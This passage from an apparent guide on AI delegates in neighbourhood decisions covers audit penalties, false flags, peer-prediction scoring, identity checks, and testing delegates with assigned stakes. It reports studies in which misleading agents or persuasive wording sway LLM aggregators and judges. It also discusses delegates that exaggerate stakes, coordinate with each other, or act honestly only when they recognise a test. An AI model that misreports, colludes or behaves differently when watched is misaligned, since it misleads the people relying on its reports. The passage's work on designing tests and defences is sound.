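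The organiser also has to estimate how much an agent would gain by lying. When Zhou and colleagues introduced a 5% error into their estimate of the benefit of being selected, the rule picked the same agents as it would have with honest reports in only 46.5% of cases. An organiser should therefore set the penalty well above the minimum or, where possible, check every claim that would decide the outcome instead of relying on large fines for a few people.

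### Who gets flagged

Suppose 1,000 people use delegates in a city's decision and 20 of the delegates exaggerate. A detector that catches 90% of exaggerators and wrongly flags 10% of honest delegates will flag 18 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980. About 84% of the 116 flagged delegates are honest. Honest delegates outnumber exaggerators by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces most of the flags.

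Running a second, equally accurate check on the 116 would leave about 16 exaggerators and 10 honest users, provided the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes may be related, though, because two detectors that look for unusually large claims will both tend to flag people whose stakes really are unusually large.

Suppose the workshop's fumes would make Caro's child ill and her true stake is −60. The true total is 30 − 10 − 60 = −40, so the workshop should not be built. If the aggregator treats her claim as an outlier and cuts it to a typical −12, the total becomes +8 and the workshop gets built. Averages and outlier filters do the most harm to people with unusually high stakes, whom a stakes-based rule is supposed to protect.

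A flag should therefore lead to a conversation or a request for documents, not to a fine or a smaller weight. Caro could show a doctor's letter about her child, but someone with an undiagnosed illness or an informal night job may have no documents. Those people need a human to hear their case before the decision takes effect.

The organiser should also compare the harm from false accusations with the harm it prevents. Suppose it checks one in ten of its 1,000 users and fines anyone it finds to have lied 125. Even if everyone is honest, it will fine about ten people in each decision, a total of 1,250. The 20 lies it deters would have gained the liars only 200, so the fines make sense only if those lies would have harmed other people by much more than that.

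### When the aggregator reads arguments

Many aggregators will read messages as well as figures, so delegates can try to influence how much weight the aggregator gives a claim. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on an agent that read answers and reasons from five others before making a final decision. The questions had known answers, and the researchers told some of the five to argue for a wrong one.

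Most models stayed mostly accurate when one or two of the five agents were misleading, but their accuracy collapsed when three were. When all five were misleading, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini showed the same pattern.

Lengthening a single misleading agent's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs also lowered accuracy on most tasks. For Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on questions whose text contained the answer, but length made little difference where the text left the answer open. Having three misleading agents appeal to credibility, logic or emotion lowered this model's accuracy by up to 7 points on the open questions but not on the others. These appeals did not make the smaller Qwen2.5 7B easier to mislead.

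Stakes resemble the open questions, since no text can establish how much a noise matters to someone. But the experiment probably overstates the influence of majorities. The deciding agent had instructions to base its answer on the other agents' responses, so when it followed three wrong answers out of five, it was partly following those instructions. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so an organiser should repeat the test on its own aggregator.

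Other studies suggest that the problem is common but hard to predict. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording in wrong solutions to maths problems swayed all 14 models it tested as judges, often leading them to score those solutions too highly. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), defendants' emotional statements could help or hurt them with simulated jurors, whose early impressions tended to last. A plea from Ana's delegate might therefore backfire, and the order in which the aggregator reads the messages might matter.

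An aggregator that ignored every argument would be no better, because Caro's delegate needs to tell it about her child. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe the same tension for judges, who have to be open to persuasion but should not just side with the better advocate. They measure this by giving model judges hard cases that had divided real appeal judges, and changing which advocates argue each side. An organiser can do the same with stakes, which also lack a known right answer. If giving Ben a more skilful advocate changes his estimated stake when his circumstances haven't changed, the aggregator is partly measuring the advocate's skill.

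### Keeping the message out of the check

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes converting each report into a standard record before anyone acts on it. The record contains the claims, the passages that support them and the stated assumptions. People can still read the persuasive language, but it doesn't enter the record as evidence. Two honest reports with the same content then have the same effect, however long or moving they are. For Ana, the record might list the size of the workshop, the rent she pays elsewhere and the figure she gave, but omit the statement that it would mean everything to her.

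His main rule is that a report may inform the decision but must not influence the evaluation of that report. Ben's explanation can help the group decide about the workshop, but the auditor who checks his night shifts should work from the employer's records and shouldn't see Ben's message or his delegate's summary. Using two separate calls to a model doesn't keep the evaluation independent if the second call receives the same text.

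Della Penna calculates how much an imperfect separation can reduce the advantage of honesty. Suppose a report's wording or the auditor's bias can shift the probability of a finding by at most ε from what an independent check would give. If the payment can vary by L depending on the finding, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most 2·L·ε. In the audit example, L is the penalty F, and a check gives honesty an advantage of 0.8F. If ε is 0.1, that advantage can fall to 0.6F, and the penalty has to rise from 125 to about 167 to compensate. If ε is 0.4, the advantage can disappear. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it increases the advantage and the possible reduction in it by the same proportion.

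This result is theoretical and requires an independent source of evidence about each person. An employer can confirm Ben's shifts, but no independent source can confirm how he feels about saws.

### Comparing reports with each other

If there is no outside evidence, an organiser might compare the neighbours' reports. Bergemann and colleagues show how this can reward honesty when one person's situation reveals something about another's. Suppose Ben and Caro each find noise in the yard either very or mildly disturbing. Half the time both find it very disturbing, and otherwise exactly one of them does. If Ben is very disturbed, he thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Caro is too. If he is only mildly disturbed, he knows that she is very disturbed.

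The organiser scores Ben's report by how well someone who gave it honestly would predict Caro's report. If Ben is mildly disturbed, an honest report scores 1 and an exaggerated one scores 7/9. If he is very disturbed, an honest report scores 5/9 on average and a false one scores 1/3. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases, so if exaggerating is worth 10 to Ben, the organiser has to pay him more than 45 per point to make honesty the better choice.

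The organiser has to know these probabilities, and the calculation assumes that Caro's report is honest. If both delegates always say "very disturbing", each scores 7/9. If both are honest, they average 2/3, so the score rewards them for exaggerating together. Two delegates on the same model may also agree because they share the model's habits rather than because their users feel alike.

Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited. This may suit a developer training its own agents, but a delegate acts for Ben, and someone would have to fund payments large enough to outweigh his interests. Comparing reports is therefore more useful for choosing which claims to check than for deciding what people pay.

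### One person, one delegate

All of these checks depend on the organiser being able to count people. A proof of personhood is a credential that shows its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one. An issuer can base it on an identity document, a biometric scan or an in-person meeting. The organiser can then accept one report per credential. Ana could still consult five delegates, but only one could report for her.

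The credential doesn't show that its holder lives near the yard, so the organiser also has to check who is entitled to take part. It also doesn't stop people from selling or lending their credentials. In the earlier example, Ana gained from inventing two tenants if each cost her less than 15, and borrowing a real cousin's credential might well cost less than that. A housing association that knows its members doesn't need this technology, but a city that invites comments online may need both a credential and proof of address.

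Stronger identity checks usually reduce privacy. A list of claimed stakes can reveal who is ill, who works nights and who is short of money, and it is more sensitive with names attached. Some people also lack identity documents or won't submit to a scan, so a strict check can exclude people with real stakes.

Keeping the identity checker and the aggregator separate can limit the damage. The checker confirms that someone is eligible but never sees their figures, and the aggregator receives the figures under a pseudonym. A new pseudonym for each decision gives more privacy, but it also lets a user caught exaggerating return with a clean record. A permanent pseudonym lets penalties carry over to later decisions, but someone may eventually work out who the user is. For small, frequent decisions among neighbours, a permanent pseudonym would protect almost nobody, because details such as Ben's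 objections to noise would identify people.

### Testing delegates with assigned stakes

The organiser knows the true stakes in a test, so it can learn things that it can't learn from live reports. It writes a set of decisions and assigns each delegate's user a value for every outcome, such as −10 for the workshop. The delegates then report under the published rule, and the organiser compares the reports and outcomes with the assigned values. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* used a similar approach, giving agents known preferences and comparing each agent's match with the one it would have got in an honest baseline.

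Each delegate should first report alone while a program submits honest figures for everyone else. Then the whole group should report in four conditions: with the same model or mixed models, and with or without messages between delegates. Using the same decisions each time makes the results easier to compare. The groups should be as large as the real ones, since small groups can behave differently from large ones. A few further comparisons help to explain the results:

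| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Reports affect the outcome, or they don't | Delegates exaggerate because it pays |
| Same model, or mixed models | Delegates share a habit or an error |
| Messages, or no messages | Delegates coordinate by talking |
| Neutral instructions, or an order to exaggerate | Delegates obey users who want to cheat |
| Plain messages to the aggregator, or long and emotional ones | The aggregator responds to wording |

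The first comparison matters because models' answers also vary for non-strategic reasons. When Zhou and colleagues asked agents to report their confidence a second time under neutral conditions, the two reports differed by an average of 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1. When selection depended on the report, the average difference was 0.387. Without the neutral condition, a tester would have attributed the full 0.387 to incentives.

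The organiser should record the inflation ratio for each delegate, how often exaggeration changed the decision, and how much welfare was lost. The loss is the true total of the best outcome minus the true total of the outcome the group got. For example, if exaggeration stops ten workshops like Ana's in 500 decisions, it has changed 2% of decisions and the welfare loss is 80. The inflation ratio alone is a poor measure of harm, because equal exaggeration on both sides can leave the decision unchanged. The organiser should also record who lost, because a small average loss may fall mostly on people with weaker delegates.

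### What the test leaves out

If the test gives a delegate its user's stake as a number, it misses the errors a delegate can make when working out the stake from an interview. The organiser can test for some of these errors by having volunteers play the users and paying them according to the outcome. A volunteer who loses $10 if the workshop goes ahead has a known stake and a real reason to exaggerate to the delegate. But people may behave differently over money than over a sick child or a lost view, and the test can't show whether the real Ben's −10 is accurate.

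A good result is also weaker evidence than a bad one. A delegate that exaggerates in a test has shown that it can, but one that reports honestly may have recognised the test and may exaggerate later. Bergemann and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a more capable agent can pass for a less capable one but not the reverse. Realistic cases make a test harder to recognise, though nobody can be sure that a delegate hasn't noticed. The test also covers only the attacks that someone thought to include, so the organiser should invite outsiders to try false identities, secret signals and persuasive messages of their own.

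### Setting the threshold and repeating the test

The organiser should set the pass threshold before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. The threshold should reflect how close the real decisions usually are. In the yard example, the workshop failed once the opponents' ratio was about 1.36 times Ana's, so a group with many decisions that close might require that neither side's ratio be more than 1.2 times the other's.

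The test also needs enough runs. Suppose the organiser will accept exaggeration changing at most 2% of decisions. If it sees no changed decisions in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, it needs about 150 runs with no changed decisions, or 500 runs with no more than four. Each of the four group conditions has to pass separately, because a good average could hide a failure in the condition most like real use.

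A pass, like an estimate of what users gain by lying to a delegate, applies only to the versions tested. The organiser should therefore repeat the test after each model update and after any change to the instructions, the decision rule or the aggregator. The organiser should also keep some test cases unpublished and write new ones each time, in case developers have trained a delegate on the old ones. If an updated delegate fails, the group can go back to the previous version or hold plain votes until a new version passes.
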